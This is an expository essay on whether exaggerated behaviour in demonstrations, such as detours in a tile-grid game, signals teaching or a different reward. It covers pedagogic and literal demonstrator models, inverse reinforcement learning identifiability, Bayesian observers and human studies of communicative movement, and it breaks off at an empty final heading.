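# Teaching or a Different Reward? Explaining Exaggerated Behavior in Demonstrations

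## The problem: is the demonstrator teaching or wanting something else?

Learning from demonstration means learning a task or skill by watching someone else do it. Psychologists study how children and adults do this, and computer scientists build programs that do it. In both cases, an observer tries to infer something from the demonstrator's behavior, often what the demonstrator values. This is harder because demonstrators don't always behave efficiently. A parent teaching a child to tie shoes goes slowly, exaggerates the movements and repeats the tricky part. But people who aren't teaching also take detours and go in circles, sometimes because they enjoy it. An observer who sees only the behavior must decide whether the demonstrator is teaching or has another reason for acting this way.

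*Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) introduced a small game that illustrates the problem. A person moves a marker across a grid, one tile at a time. Entering the yellow goal tile earns 10 points and ends the round. White tiles are worth 0 points. Orange, purple and blue are each either a safe color (0 points) or a dangerous one (-2 points), and the person knows which are which but the observer does not. Suppose the person could reach the goal over white tiles but instead takes a longer route over several orange ones.

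The person may be teaching, walking across the orange tiles to show an observer that they are harmless. Or the person may like orange and take the detour because each orange tile gives a small reward. Both explanations fit the path, but they give a learner different advice for the next grid. If the person was teaching, the learner should cross orange when it lies on the way and otherwise ignore it. If the person likes orange, a learner who wants to act on the person's values should seek orange out, even if that makes the route longer.

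*Exaggeration* is any departure from the most efficient behavior for the task as the observer understands it, such as a detour, a loop, a repetition or an overdrawn movement. A *literal demonstrator* acts only to obtain the task reward and ignores any observer. A *pedagogic demonstrator* also values raising an observer's belief in the truth and plans actions accordingly. Under the *teaching hypothesis*, the exaggeration comes from a pedagogic demonstrator with the ordinary task reward. Under the *different-reward hypothesis*, it comes from a literal demonstrator who values the detour or movement itself.

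### Reward, efficiency and noise

A reward function specifies how much the demonstrator values each state or action. In the grid, it assigns one number to each tile color. The goal and the white tiles have known values, and the other three colors have two possible values each, so there are eight possible reward functions. Because the values depend on color rather than position, what the observer learns about orange also applies to grids with different layouts.

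Efficient behavior collects as much reward as possible, and by that standard alone the detour over safe orange tiles is efficient. A reviewer of *Showing versus doing* (2016) objected, in the reviews NIPS published, that longer paths over safe tiles earn the same points as shorter ones, so nothing is wrong with them unless the players have some reason to hurry. The models provide that reason with a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) sets it at 0.99 for simulated players who merely do the task. Four extra steps then reduce the value of the 10-point goal by about 4 percent, or 0.4 points.

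So the detour is only slightly inefficient. This makes the observer's job harder, because either a slight wish to teach or a slight preference for orange is enough to produce it.

People also don't always pick the best action. Models of noisy choice account for this by making better actions more likely but not certain. A parameter called the temperature sets the amount of noise. When it is near zero, the person almost always takes the best action, and when it is very high, the person chooses almost at random. One odd step is therefore weak evidence of anything but noise. A long run of odd steps is harder to explain as noise, because the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

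Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs this model backwards by inferring a reward function from observed behavior, given an assumption about how behavior follows from reward. In the Bayesian version that Ho and colleagues use in the 2016 paper, the observer considers how probable the observed path would be under each of the eight reward functions, and shifts belief toward the functions that make it more probable. If stepping on orange lost the person 2 points, doing so when a white tile was just as convenient would be a big mistake. Seeing someone do this therefore makes the observer believe less in the four reward functions where orange is dangerous and more in the four where it is safe.

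The same calculation shows why a teacher would take a detour. Efficient behavior can reveal little about things the demonstrator had no reason to touch. If a person walks straight to the goal over white tiles, the observer learns almost nothing about the orange ones, which may be dangerous or may just not have been on the way.

IRL usually relies on the assumption that the demonstrator is only doing the task. Exaggeration is a problem because a demonstrator who plans with an observer in mind breaks that assumption.

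### What people do when asked to show

The 2016 paper used the tile grid to test whether people exaggerate when they teach. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) reanalyzed the data as Experiment 1a in *Communication in Action*. The sixty participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Two were excluded because of recording errors, leaving 58.

All participants trained first. In a learning round, they walked the grid without knowing which colors were safe and saw their points change as they went. In the next round, they applied what they had learned to a new layout, without feedback. They did this for all eight reward functions, so they knew firsthand what it is like to need information about colors.

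Then the experimenters split them into two groups of 29. Both groups learned at the start of each round which colors were safe, and won or lost points, worth 2 cents each, depending on the tiles they stepped on. The Do group got no further instructions. The experimenters told the Show group that another person would see their moves but not their points, that this partner would then play on a different grid, and that the partner's points would go toward the participant's own bonus. (They actually paid everyone in the Show group as if the partner had played perfectly.) The different grid matters because if the partner had faced the same one, the best lesson would have been the efficient path itself, which the partner could have copied.

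People in the Do group took efficient routes, while those in the Show group wandered in a recognizable pattern. They passed through several safe colors, stayed on safe colored tiles when safe white ones were available, and went back and forth across the border between two safe colors. Colored tiles made up a larger share of their paths (regression coefficient 2.59 on the log-odds scale, standard error 0.47). Assuming the usual coding of the two groups, their odds of being on a colored tile were about 13 times those of the Do group.

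The raw averages in the 2016 paper look much closer, at 87 percent colored tiles for Show and 82 percent for Do. But that measure counts tiles only after a path first touches a colored one, so it misses much of the difference between people who go out of their way to reach color and people who never do.

The Show group also visited a greater variety of colors. Ho and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when all the colored tiles on a path have the same color and grows as the visits spread more evenly over several. Entropy averaged 0.50 for Show and 0.39 for Do, and the estimated effect of the instruction in the later regression was 0.16. The groups differed most in looping, with an average of 1.38 returns to an already visited tile in the Show group and 0.10 in the Do group. They did not differ in points won, as one would expect if the wandering stayed on safe tiles.

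The Do group made almost no loops, so ordinary noise, boredom or clumsiness rarely produces this behavior in this game. One of the conference reviewers wondered whether showing might just be doing with more randomness, but model comparisons in both papers count against that.

A companion experiment in the 2016 paper found the same tendency where exaggerating the route seems pointless. The grid had three possible goals, and entering one already revealed its location. People asked to show the goal still favored the route that distinguished it early from the other two, taking it in 1.82 of 3 rounds on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing the task. When the goal was in the corner, the people showing it also swerved more on the way, which the paper's model had not predicted.

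### What the experiment rules out by design

All this supports the claim that people exaggerate when asked to teach. But the experiment cannot show whether someone who exaggerates is teaching, which is what an observer outside the experiment needs to know.

Each colored tile was worth either 0 or -2 points, so participants could not earn anything by standing on one, and they knew this from training. The design therefore ruled out the different-reward hypothesis for every participant, at least as far as points were concerned. When the researchers later showed the recorded paths to new participants, these observers had to judge each color as safe or dangerous and could not answer that the person liked it.

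The restriction also applies to the machine learning part of the 2016 paper. Ho and colleagues fed the human paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which recovered the true reward function better from Show paths than from Do paths. Unlike the eight-way calculation above, this algorithm can assign any number to a color. But the researchers constrained the values of all tiles other than the goal to be zero or negative, so orange could be harmless at best.

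Suppose the constraint were relaxed so that orange could also be worth +1. A path with three orange tiles, each visited once, would then total 13 points for someone who likes orange, 10 for someone who is indifferent and 4 for someone whom orange hurts. An observer who assumes the walker is simply doing the task, and who considers only the last two options, concludes that orange is safe, which is correct if the walker was teaching. If the same observer also considers the +1 option, lingering on orange starts to look like a taste for orange. Behavior that makes a demonstration clear within the narrow set of rewards can therefore make it misleading within a wider one. The finding that standard IRL benefits from teaching may not hold with a wider set, and these data don't settle whether it does.

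The data also don't show how often a detour comes from a teacher, because the experimenters decided who would teach. They measured how teachers behave and how people with neither a pupil nor a preference behave, but they had no comparison group of people who like orange and have nobody to teach.

Human observers sometimes infer that a person is communicating and sometimes that the person just wants to make the movements. Gong, Jiang and colleagues, in *Communicating through Acting*, filmed an actress making identical movements, such as drinking, with the relevant object in her hand, untouched within reach, or absent. Thirty students rated how communicative she seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was highest with the untouched object, at 5.29, compared with 4.23 with the object in hand and 3.87 with no object, so people saw the most communication when they could recognize a practical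 goal that the movement was failing to achieve. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, report that when neither a practical goal nor communication is plausible, as when no audience is in sight, people conclude that the person just wanted to make those movements. When an observer is present, people again infer communication. These findings are about what people infer, and those inferences can be wrong.

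The detour may also have a cause other than teaching or a different reward. The person may have slipped or pressed the wrong key. An obstacle that the observer cannot see may block the short route. *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively* (2003) reports that 12-month-olds who watched animated figures inferred a hidden obstacle from the path a figure took, while 9-month-olds did not. The person may also hold a false belief, such as that white tiles are dangerous, and be walking around them for that reason. Or the detour may be a habit left over from a grid where it was rewarded. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, stress that people often act from a history of reinforcement rather than a plan, and that it is a mistake to read every action as planned. Ruling out teaching is therefore not enough to show that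 the person likes orange.

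## Two models that produce the same inefficient path

To see how closely a teacher's detour can match that of someone who likes orange, we can model each person as a procedure for choosing moves and run both procedures on the same small grid. The procedures come from *Communication in Action*, where Ho and colleagues used them to simulate players of the tile game. Moves in that game always lead where the player intends, so the formulas below don't average over possible outcomes.

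### The literal demonstrator and the literal observer

A literal demonstrator rates each move by its action value, which is the reward on the tile it leads to plus the discounted value of carrying on as well as possible from there:

$$Q_r(s,a) = r(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_r(s',a')$$

Here $s$ is the current tile, $a$ the move, $s'$ the tile it leads to, $r$ the reward function and $\gamma$ the discount factor. On a white grid with the 10-point goal six moves away and $\gamma = 0.95$, a first move toward the goal has a value of $10 \times 0.95^5$, or about 7.74. A first move in the opposite direction has a value of $10 \times 0.95^7$, or about 6.98, because the person then has to come back.

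Noisy choice turns these values into probabilities:

$$\pi_r(a \mid s) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{Q_r(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q_r(s,a')/\tau}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{4}$$

With probability $\varepsilon$ the person slips and goes in one of the four directions at random. Otherwise the person chooses by action value, at temperature $\tau$. Ho and colleagues set both numbers to 0.05 in their simulations. At that temperature, a person choosing by value is about 22,000 times less likely to pick a move half a point worse than the best one than to pick the best one. Almost every mistake is therefore a slip, and a slip in any particular direction has a probability of 1.25 percent.

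The literal observer assumes that the demonstrator works this way and updates by Bayes' rule after every move. If $b(r)$ is the observer's belief in reward function $r$ before the move, the belief afterwards is

$$b'(r) = \frac{\pi_r(a \mid s)\, b(r)}{\sum_{q} \pi_q(a \mid s)\, b(q)}$$

where the sum runs over all eight reward functions. The observer judges each move from the tile where the person now stands. How the person got there no longer matters.

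Suppose the person stands on a white tile from which two equally short routes lead to the goal, one to the right over an orange tile and one downward over white. If orange is safe, the two moves are equally good, and the person makes each with a probability of 48.75 percent. If orange is dangerous, stepping on it loses 2 points, so the person does it only by mistake, with a probability of 1.25 percent. Seeing the person step on orange multiplies the odds that orange is safe by 39. An observer who started at 50 percent is now 97.5 percent sure that it is. The observer's belief in the true reward function, one of eight candidates, rises from 12.5 percent to about 24.4 percent.

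### Adding a wish to teach

The pedagogic demonstrator uses the same ingredients but also keeps track of what the observer believes:

$$Q_r(s,b,a) = r(s') + \beta\,[\,b'(r) - b(r)\,] + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_r(s',b',a')$$

The middle term is the belief bonus. The demonstrator uses the literal observer's formula to forecast $b'$, the belief after the move, and earns extra reward if the belief in the true reward function $r$ goes up or loses reward if it goes down. The weight $\beta$ converts belief into points. Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the observer from the calculation and leaves the literal demonstrator. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) uses the same equations for a person teaching a robot, with $\kappa$ in place of $\beta$.

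Without discounting, the bonuses over a whole demonstration add up to something simple. If the observer's belief in the truth starts at $b_0$ and stands at $b_T$ after the last move, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta\,(b_t - b_{t-1}) = \beta\,(b_T - b_0)$$

because every belief in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The demonstrator's total thus depends only on where the observer ends up. Confusing the observer and then putting things right earns nothing extra. With $\beta = 10$ and a starting belief of 1/8, a demonstrator can earn at most 8.75 points from teaching, a little less than the goal is worth.

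Those points are split unevenly among the colors. Settling the first color for certain raises belief in the true reward function from 1/8 to 1/4, the second raises it to 1/2, and the third raises it to 1. These steps earn 1.25, 2.5 and 5 points, so a teacher has the strongest reason to show whichever color comes last. This unevenness is an artifact of measuring belief in the whole reward function instead of color by color.

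Discounting makes the cancellation slightly inexact. An early rise in belief counts for more than a late one, so the teacher prefers to show things early. The teacher even gains slightly when the belief rises and then falls straight back. With $\beta = 10$, a rise of 0.1 followed by an equal fall on the next move leaves 0.05 points. The distortion would be bigger if the demonstrator earned points for the level of the belief on every move instead of for its rises. The teacher would then have a good reason to stay in the grid forever after convincing the observer.

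The literal demonstrator is the special case $\beta = 0$, so Ho and colleagues fitted both models to each participant to test whether adding the observer helps explain what people do. In the Do group, the improvement from adding the observer was small enough to be due to chance (a chi-square statistic of 100.8, where chance alone would give about 87, $p = .15$). In the Show group, the statistic was 391.6. The average estimate of $\beta$ was 5.31 in the Show group and 2.55 in the Do group. Because the estimates cannot go below zero, random variation alone pushes their average up, so the Do group's average doesn't mean that its members were teaching half-heartedly.

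This is good evidence that the exaggeration comes from teaching rather than noise. But the rival model always had the ordinary task reward, so the test provides no evidence for or against the different-reward hypothesis.

### Observer-aware planning in general

The pedagogic demonstrator belongs to a wider family of models that Miura and Zilberstein call observer-aware Markov decision processes in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The observer-aware version adds a set of types, which are things the observer might want to know about the agent, such as its goal. It also adds a function that turns the history so far into the belief about the type that the observer is assumed to hold, and the reward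 can depend on that belief. In the tile game, the types are the eight reward functions, and the belief function is the literal observer's update.

Depending on its reward, an agent may try to make its goal obvious to an observer or try to hide it. In one of Miura and Zilberstein's mazes, an agent that is heading for goal A and wants the observer to know it begins with a detour to the south. Under the observer's model, a southward first move has a probability of about 0.08 if the goal is A and 0.05 if it is B, so the first step is weak evidence, and the observer's confidence builds as the agent continues. When the agent also wants to avoid looking random, the detour shrinks. The size of an exaggeration therefore depends on everything the agent wants the observer to believe. It also depends on how much efficiency the agent is willing to give up. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf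 Planners* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that a planner can keep increasing legibility by making the plan less efficient.

Miura and Zilberstein prove that planning of this kind with a Bayesian observer is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Their exact method failed on some of their own small examples. Ho and colleagues do not claim that people carry out these calculations. Their model describes the problem a teacher solves, and people may solve it with a shortcut.

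### One detour, two explanations

A row has seven tiles, numbered 0 to 6. The person starts on tile 0 and the goal is tile 6. The tiles in between are white. The row above is also white, except for one orange tile above tile 2. Orange tiles are safe.

The straight route takes six moves to the right. The detour goes right, up, right onto the orange tile, down, and then right four times, so the person reaches the orange tile on move 3 and the goal on move 8. A reward counts in full on the first move and is multiplied by 0.95 for each move after that. The goal is worth $10 \times 0.95^5 = 7.738$ points by the straight route and $10 \times 0.95^7 = 6.983$ by the detour, which is about 0.754 points less.

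A reward on move 3 carries a weight of $0.95^2 = 0.9025$. For a teacher with $\beta = 10$, the value used in the simulations, the detour pays if the step onto orange raises the observer's belief in the truth by at least

$$\frac{0.754}{10 \times 0.9025} \approx 0.084$$

For someone who likes orange, the inefficient path is worth taking if a visit is worth at least $0.754 / 0.9025 \approx 0.836$ points. Neither number is extreme, since the liking is less than a tenth of the goal's value and the rise in belief is smaller than the observer's gain from becoming certain about a single color.

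After the second move, the person stands on the white tile to the left of the orange one, with two equally short ways on to the goal. As calculated earlier, stepping onto orange from there raises the belief from 0.125 to 0.244. This rise of 0.119 exceeds the threshold, so the detour leaves the teacher about 0.32 points better off than the straight route, which does not change the belief.

A liking worth 1.19 points has the same effect as the teacher's bonus on that step. Whether the two people also behave alike afterwards depends on the kind of liking. The table gives the discounted total for each type of person on four plans. In the third plan, the person steps off the orange tile and back onto it before going to the goal, and in the fourth, the person repeats this forever.

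| Person | Straight to the goal | One visit to orange | Two visits | Never finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal, no liking for orange | 7.74 | 6.98 | 6.30 | 0 |
| Teacher, $\beta = 10$ | 7.74 | 8.06 | 7.42 | 1.12 |
| Likes every visit, worth 1.19 | 7.74 | 8.06 | 8.34 | 10.99 |
| Likes the first visit only, worth 1.19 | 7.74 | 8.06 | 7.37 | 1.07 |

### A liking that never runs out

The person who likes every visit equally never gets to the goal. This holds for any fixed liking strong enough to justify the original detour, not just the value 1.19. After the first visit, the person is on the orange tile, five moves from the goal. Stepping back and returning to orange gives one more visit and delays the goal by two moves, which is the same trade as the original detour. The second visit is therefore worthwhile if it brings at least 0.836 points, the same threshold as for the first, and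 every later visit has that threshold too.

So an observer who sees the person visit orange once and then head for the goal has some evidence against a fixed per-visit liking. The evidence is weaker when the detour passes several orange tiles. Suppose the tiles above 2, 3 and 4 are all orange, and the person walks across them on moves 3, 4 and 5. The detour still adds two moves but now includes three orange visits, so a liking of about 0.29 points per visit is enough to justify it. The person would need a liking of about 0.45 to keep stepping back and forth between orange tiles forever. Someone whose liking lies between these figures crosses the orange tiles once and then goes to the goal. The +1 liking from the earlier example is well above this range. Standing on orange forever at 1 point per move is worth 20 points at this discount, twice the value of the goal.

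A liking for only the first visit to orange is harder to distinguish from teaching. Someone who just wants to have been on orange makes one detour and then finishes, as the teacher does. If the first visit raised the observer's belief by a fixed amount and nothing else affected that belief, a first-visit liking worth $\beta$ times that amount would give every route the same total as the teacher's bonus does. The two people would then make each choice with the same probability at every level of noise.

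In the model, the teacher and the tourist don't quite match. The second visit still informs the observer slightly, so the teacher's total for two visits is 7.42 and the tourist's is 7.37. They also differ in how they approach the tile. The person could instead go right twice, step straight up onto orange, come back down and continue. This detour also touches orange on move 3 and takes eight moves, so the tourist likes both detours equally, but the teacher prefers the first. Stepping up from tile 2 wastes two moves whether or not orange is safe, so the literal observer can only explain it as a slip, which has a 1.25 percent probability in both cases. The observer's belief therefore doesn't change, and the teacher loses 0.754 points without conveying any information.

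The second difference depends on the noise settings. An observer who expects more gradual noise and fewer outright slips would learn something from the straight step up as well. The settings also affect how much a teacher repeats. At a temperature of 0.05 a second visit is nearly worthless as a lesson, yet people in the Show group returned to earlier tiles more than once per round on average. When Ho and colleagues fitted the model to that group, they also estimated how noisy a demonstrator the participants thought the observer expected, and the average temperature was 1.64. With the group's average estimates, the step onto orange would only a little more than double the odds that orange is safe, instead of multiplying them by 39. A second visit would then raise the belief nearly three quarters as much as the first. Repetition therefore doesn't by itself point to a liking. (At the group's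 average $\beta$, though, neither visit would repay two extra moves in this small grid, so these averages alone don't explain the loops.)

### Why some reward always fits

The liking can always be adjusted to match the teacher in a single known environment, not only in a toy grid, provided that the person's choice depends only on the current state. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions that make a given policy (a rule giving the move for each state) optimal. They found that the set is large and treated this as a central difficulty of IRL.

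One reward in the set is trivial. If every state has the same reward and no move ends the game early, all policies tie, so the observed one is optimal. If rewards can depend on moves as well as tiles, it's just as easy to build one that makes only the observed policy optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) does this in a proof by giving 0 for each move the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. Applied to the detour, this reward describes a person who minds every departure from that exact path and has no interest in the goal. This is absurd as psychology, but watching the person longer in the same grid would not refute it. Ng and Russell suggested heuristics for choosing within the set, such as preferring the reward under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. These heuristics always produce an answer, but the behavior does not guarantee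 that it is the right one.

Noise doesn't remove the problem, even though noisy choices reveal how strongly a person prefers one move to another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider demonstrators who choose by the temperature rule, without random slips, and an observer who knows the exact probability of every move in every state. Choose any number $v(s)$ for each state. Then the reward

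$$f(s,a) = \tau \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, v(s')$$

produces exactly those probabilities, and $v(s)$ turns out to be the value of being in state $s$. A count shows why there is so much freedom. In a grid with $n$ tiles and four moves per tile, the reward consists of $4n$ numbers. The observed probabilities fix only $3n$ of them, because the four probabilities on each tile must add up to 1. That leaves one free number per tile.

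Setting every $v(s)$ to zero gives the simplest of these rewards, which describes a person who likes each move according to how often they make it and expects the same future reward from every tile. Most other choices of $v$ describe someone who plans ahead. The observer can infer only the sum of a move's immediate reward and the future reward it leads to, so a liking for the orange tile can be replaced by a liking for what comes after it without changing the behavior. Observing the person in other environments can distinguish the two.

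### When a liking for places is not enough

These results allow the reward to depend on the move as well as the tile. An observer may find that too permissive and consider only rewards that depend on the tile. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition under which such a reward can reproduce a noisy policy. In a grid, if two tiles can each be reached in one move from either of two starting points, the person's odds of choosing one over the other must be the same from both, because the value of a move depends only on the tile it leads to.

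The teacher violates this. From the white tile beside orange, the person can step right onto orange or down to tile 1. From tile 2, the person can reach the same two tiles by stepping up or left. While the observer is still ignorant, a teacher on the white tile strongly prefers orange because that step is informative. On tile 2, the same teacher has no preference, because neither step is informative and both leave the person two moves away from an informative visit. No assignment of values to tiles reproduces both choices, but a reward on moves could, by making the step onto orange from the left attractive.

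A different obstacle arises when the teacher returns to a tile. The teacher turns up from tile 1 toward orange while the observer is ignorant, then returns to tile 1 after the lesson and walks straight on to the goal. The grid has not changed, so to someone who ignores the observer's belief, the teacher seems to remember having been on orange. Miura and Zilberstein make the general point that a reward that depends on the observer's belief depends on history, because the belief is computed from history.

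A reward on tiles and moves has no memory, and Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that there are tasks no such reward can capture. One of their examples has two states with two actions in each, and three of the four possible policies are acceptable. Any reward that makes all three optimal makes the fourth optimal too. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a related case in which the acceptable policies are those that choose different actions in the two states.

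That second case resembles a teacher's situation. Suppose a route has two places where the person could turn aside to touch orange, with the same penalty at each, and an observer needs to see it only once. Ignoring discounting, the teacher is equally happy to turn aside at either place but doesn't want to do both or neither. If a memoryless reward makes turning aside and walking on equally good at each place, then doing both is as good as doing one. Someone with that reward who chooses at random at each place would touch orange twice on a quarter of the trips and never on another quarter.

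A single path may not reveal any of this. The eight-move detour never crosses itself, so each tile on it corresponds to one stage of the lesson, and a memoryless reward on tiles and moves can make that path the best one. Such a reward has trouble explaining the behavior when the teacher's best move on some tile changes with what the observer has learned, and the person is seen on that tile both before and after the change.

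Even then, the copy fails only because the observer has decided what a reward may depend on. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025) explain in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* that an observer-aware process becomes an ordinary one when the state includes the history or, for a Bayesian observer, the current belief. The construction with 0 and −1 then works again, with "tile 1, orange already visited" and "tile 1, orange not yet visited" as separate states. The result is a literal demonstrator who ignores any audience, but whose tastes depend on where they have been and change exactly when an onlooker would have learned something.

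## Weighing the two explanations after one demonstration

A demonstrator might take the same detour because they like orange or because they want to teach, so an observer who has seen one demonstration can't choose between these explanations by checking which one fits. The observer can still compare them using Bayes' rule, which combines how likely each explanation was beforehand with how probable the path is under each.

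### Inferring reward and intent together

A literal observer takes it for granted that the demonstrator is just doing the task, and a *pragmatic observer* takes it for granted that the demonstrator is teaching. An *uncertain observer* assumes neither and infers the reward function $r$ and the intent $i$ (literal or pedagogic) together. After a demonstration $D$, their joint probability is

$$P(r,i \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid r,i)\,P(r,i)}{\sum_{r',i'} P(D \mid r',i')\,P(r',i')}$$

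The two demonstrator models give $P(D \mid r,i)$. The observer calculates the probability of teaching by summing the joint probabilities of each reward function and a pedagogic intent.

The table shows an example with three explanations and invented numbers. Dividing each product in the fourth column by their sum, 0.2425, gives the last column.

| Explanation | Probability before | Probability of the detour | Product | Probability after |
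|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with the ordinary reward | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.1800 | 0.74 |
| Literal, likes orange | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.0300 | 0.12 |
| Literal, ordinary reward, noise | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.0325 | 0.13 |

The detour is strong evidence against noise, lowering its probability from 65 percent to 13. It doesn't help an observer tell whether the person is teaching or likes orange, because it is equally probable under both explanations. Teaching remains six times as probable as liking orange. If the observer's priors for these two explanations were swapped, the same path would leave the observer 74 percent sure that the person likes orange.

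Equal probabilities are an assumption, and a detailed enough model can assign different ones. In the seven-tile row, someone who likes only the first visit to orange is indifferent between two detours of the same length, but a teacher prefers the one that informs the observer. If the person who likes orange takes each detour with probability 0.3 and the teacher takes the informative one with probability 0.6, seeing the informative detour doubles the ratio in favor of teaching to 12:1. This requires the observer to know what the teacher expects an observer to learn from each step, which in that row depended on the noise settings.

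### Many tastes, many lessons

The table assigns 0.05 to one specific taste. An observer who gives 0.05 to unusual tastes in general has to divide it among all of them, and most of them make some other path more likely. Suppose there are ten equally likely tastes, and only the liking for orange makes the detour 60 percent probable. People with the other nine take it only by mistake, with a probability of 0.05. The average probability of the detour across the ten tastes is 0.105, which makes teaching about 34 times as probable as an unusual taste.

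Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, use this argument to explain why people don't usually conclude that someone is moving just for the sake of moving. Any movement fits some goal of that kind, so the goals as a class don't predict any particular movement, and each goal has only a small share of the prior probability.

The argument also weakens the case for teaching. A teacher has many possible lessons and many ways to give each one. Someone who wants to show that both orange and purple are safe may start with either, so 0.6 is a generous figure for a detour over orange. How much the observer should favor teaching therefore depends on how finely they divide each explanation, and no way of dividing them is obviously correct.

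### Explaining away

The explanations in the table are mutually exclusive, so any probability one gains must come from the others. But a person's taste and intent are separate, and someone can both like orange and be teaching. Evidence for one cause still lowers the probability of the other because one cause is enough to account for the detour, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

Suppose that 30 percent of people are teaching and 5 percent like orange, and that the two are unrelated. A person takes the detour with probability 0.6 if they are teaching, like orange, or both, and with probability 0.05 otherwise. Seeing the detour raises the probability that the person likes orange from 5 percent to about 13 percent. That probability falls back to 5 percent if the observer then learns that the person was teaching, and rises to about 39 percent if the observer learns that they were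 not.

So finding out that someone was teaching removes the reason the detour gave for suspecting that they like orange. It is not evidence that they dislike orange or don't care about it. Here the probability that they like orange falls all the way back to 5 percent, because liking orange doesn't make the detour any more likely once the person is teaching. If teaching and liking orange together made the detour 90 percent probable, that probability would be about 7 percent instead.

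### An uncertain observer at work

Ho and colleagues built a model of an uncertain observer and gave it the paths people produced in their experiments. In the tile game, the model assigned a higher probability that the player was trying to inform someone to paths from the Show group than to paths from the Do group, with an estimated difference of 0.09. The probability it assigned to the true reward function was also higher after Show paths, by 0.23.

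A second experiment repeated the test with a task about teaching how part of a grid worked. Eighty players crossed a grid to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step and 10 points on every red tile. A player who stepped off a green tile sometimes moved two tiles instead of one, which could carry them over a red tile. The green tiles in a round were either all strong, giving the long jump three times in four, or all weak, giving it one time in four. Both groups of players knew which. The Show group also knew that a partner would watch them and have to say whether the tiles were strong or weak. Players in the Show group jumped more often and took more jumps that risked landing on red. The uncertain observer separated the groups better here, with an effect of 0.17.

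Both effects are statistically solid but small, since an observer that could tell the two groups apart perfectly would show a difference of 1. But being unsure about intent did not harm learning much. In the jumping task, Show paths increased belief in the right answer more than Do paths did, by 0.08 for a literal observer, 0.09 for the uncertain one and 0.11 for a pragmatic one.

These results show that teaching changes behavior in ways a model can detect when the alternative is ordinary play, but they don't test whether it can distinguish teaching from a different reward. In the tile game, the model, like the human observers, could only judge colors safe or dangerous, so it could not represent someone liking orange. In the jumping task, the only unknown was how the green tiles worked, so the model could not represent someone enjoying jumping. If we remove the possibility that the person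 likes orange from the table above, the observer becomes 85 percent sure that a person walking over orange is teaching, even when that person actually likes orange.

One result from the jumping task suggests that this is a practical worry. When Ho and colleagues fitted both demonstrator models to the Do group, the teaching model fitted better than the literal one (a chi-square statistic of 174.3, where chance alone would give about 117), although nobody had asked these people to teach. Some of them may have jumped out of curiosity or for fun, or the literal model may have been wrong about them in some more ordinary way. When teaching is the only alternative to efficient play plus noise, the comparison counts behavior with other causes as teaching.

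### When people see communication

Human observers face the same choice when they watch someone move oddly. Royka and colleagues showed people videos of a dot representing an anthropologist walking around an island. She was either going about her work or signaling to a helicopter overhead, and viewers rated from 1 to 7 how likely she was to be signaling. The instructions said she would be signaling in about half of the videos. This made the prior roughly even, so the ratings mostly reflect how viewers interpreted the path.

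Inefficiency alone was not what mattered most. Someone who zigzags toward a tree is inefficient but is still plausibly going to the tree. Royka and colleagues argue that people infer communication when a movement is improbable under every goal that involves changing or reaching something in the physical world, which they call world-directed goals. Their model computes

$$P(W \mid a) \propto P(W) \sum_{g} P(a \mid g)\,P(g \mid W)$$

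where $a$ is the path, $W$ is the hypothesis that the walker has some world-directed goal, and the sum runs over all the goals she might have. If even one likely goal accounts well for the path, the sum is large and the path looks like ordinary business. The model's verdicts correlated with the ratings at 0.77. People also cared about speed, which the model ignored. They gave higher ratings than it predicted to paths that retraced themselves, which soon rule out any destination, and lower ratings to paths that wandered inefficiently in one general direction.

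Adding an obstacle changes the answer without changing the path. Royka, Aboody and Jara-Ettinger (2018), in *Movement as a message*, first reported an experiment in which viewers saw each of twelve paths twice, once over open ground and once hemmed in by lakes that forced the walker to take that route. The average rating fell from 4.64 over open ground to 2.99 between the lakes, and in a later replication by Royka and colleagues it fell from 4.92 to 3.06. Viewers were therefore not just reacting to complicated shapes. (People who send signals seem to know this, since Royka, Schouwstra and colleagues, in *I Know You Know I’m Signaling*, found that they pick movements that match none of the practical goals nearby.)

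The lakes in this experiment, like a wall beside the orange tile in the grid, make the path reasonable under the ordinary explanation. If the detour also had a probability of 0.6 under the third explanation in the table, all three explanations would return to their priors. Teaching would drop from 74 percent to 30 and the liking from 12 percent to 5, but the ratio between them would still be 6:1. The lower ratings show that people stop looking for a special explanation when they have an ordinary one, but not which special explanation they should prefer when the lakes are absent.

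Viewers might also have said "signaling" because they couldn't think of anything else. Royka and colleagues showed the same paths to other people without mentioning communication, then asked them what the anthropologist might be doing and how hard it was to come up with an answer. If odd paths were very hard to explain in other ways, difficulty should have risen sharply with oddness. In the original study, the correlation between the two was 0.10, with a confidence interval that easily included zero. In the replication it was 0.38 and the interval did not include zero, so odd paths may be somewhat harder to explain, but people could still think of other goals for them. An observer who wants a different explanation for a detour will rarely have trouble finding one, which makes the priors more important.

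### Movement as its own goal

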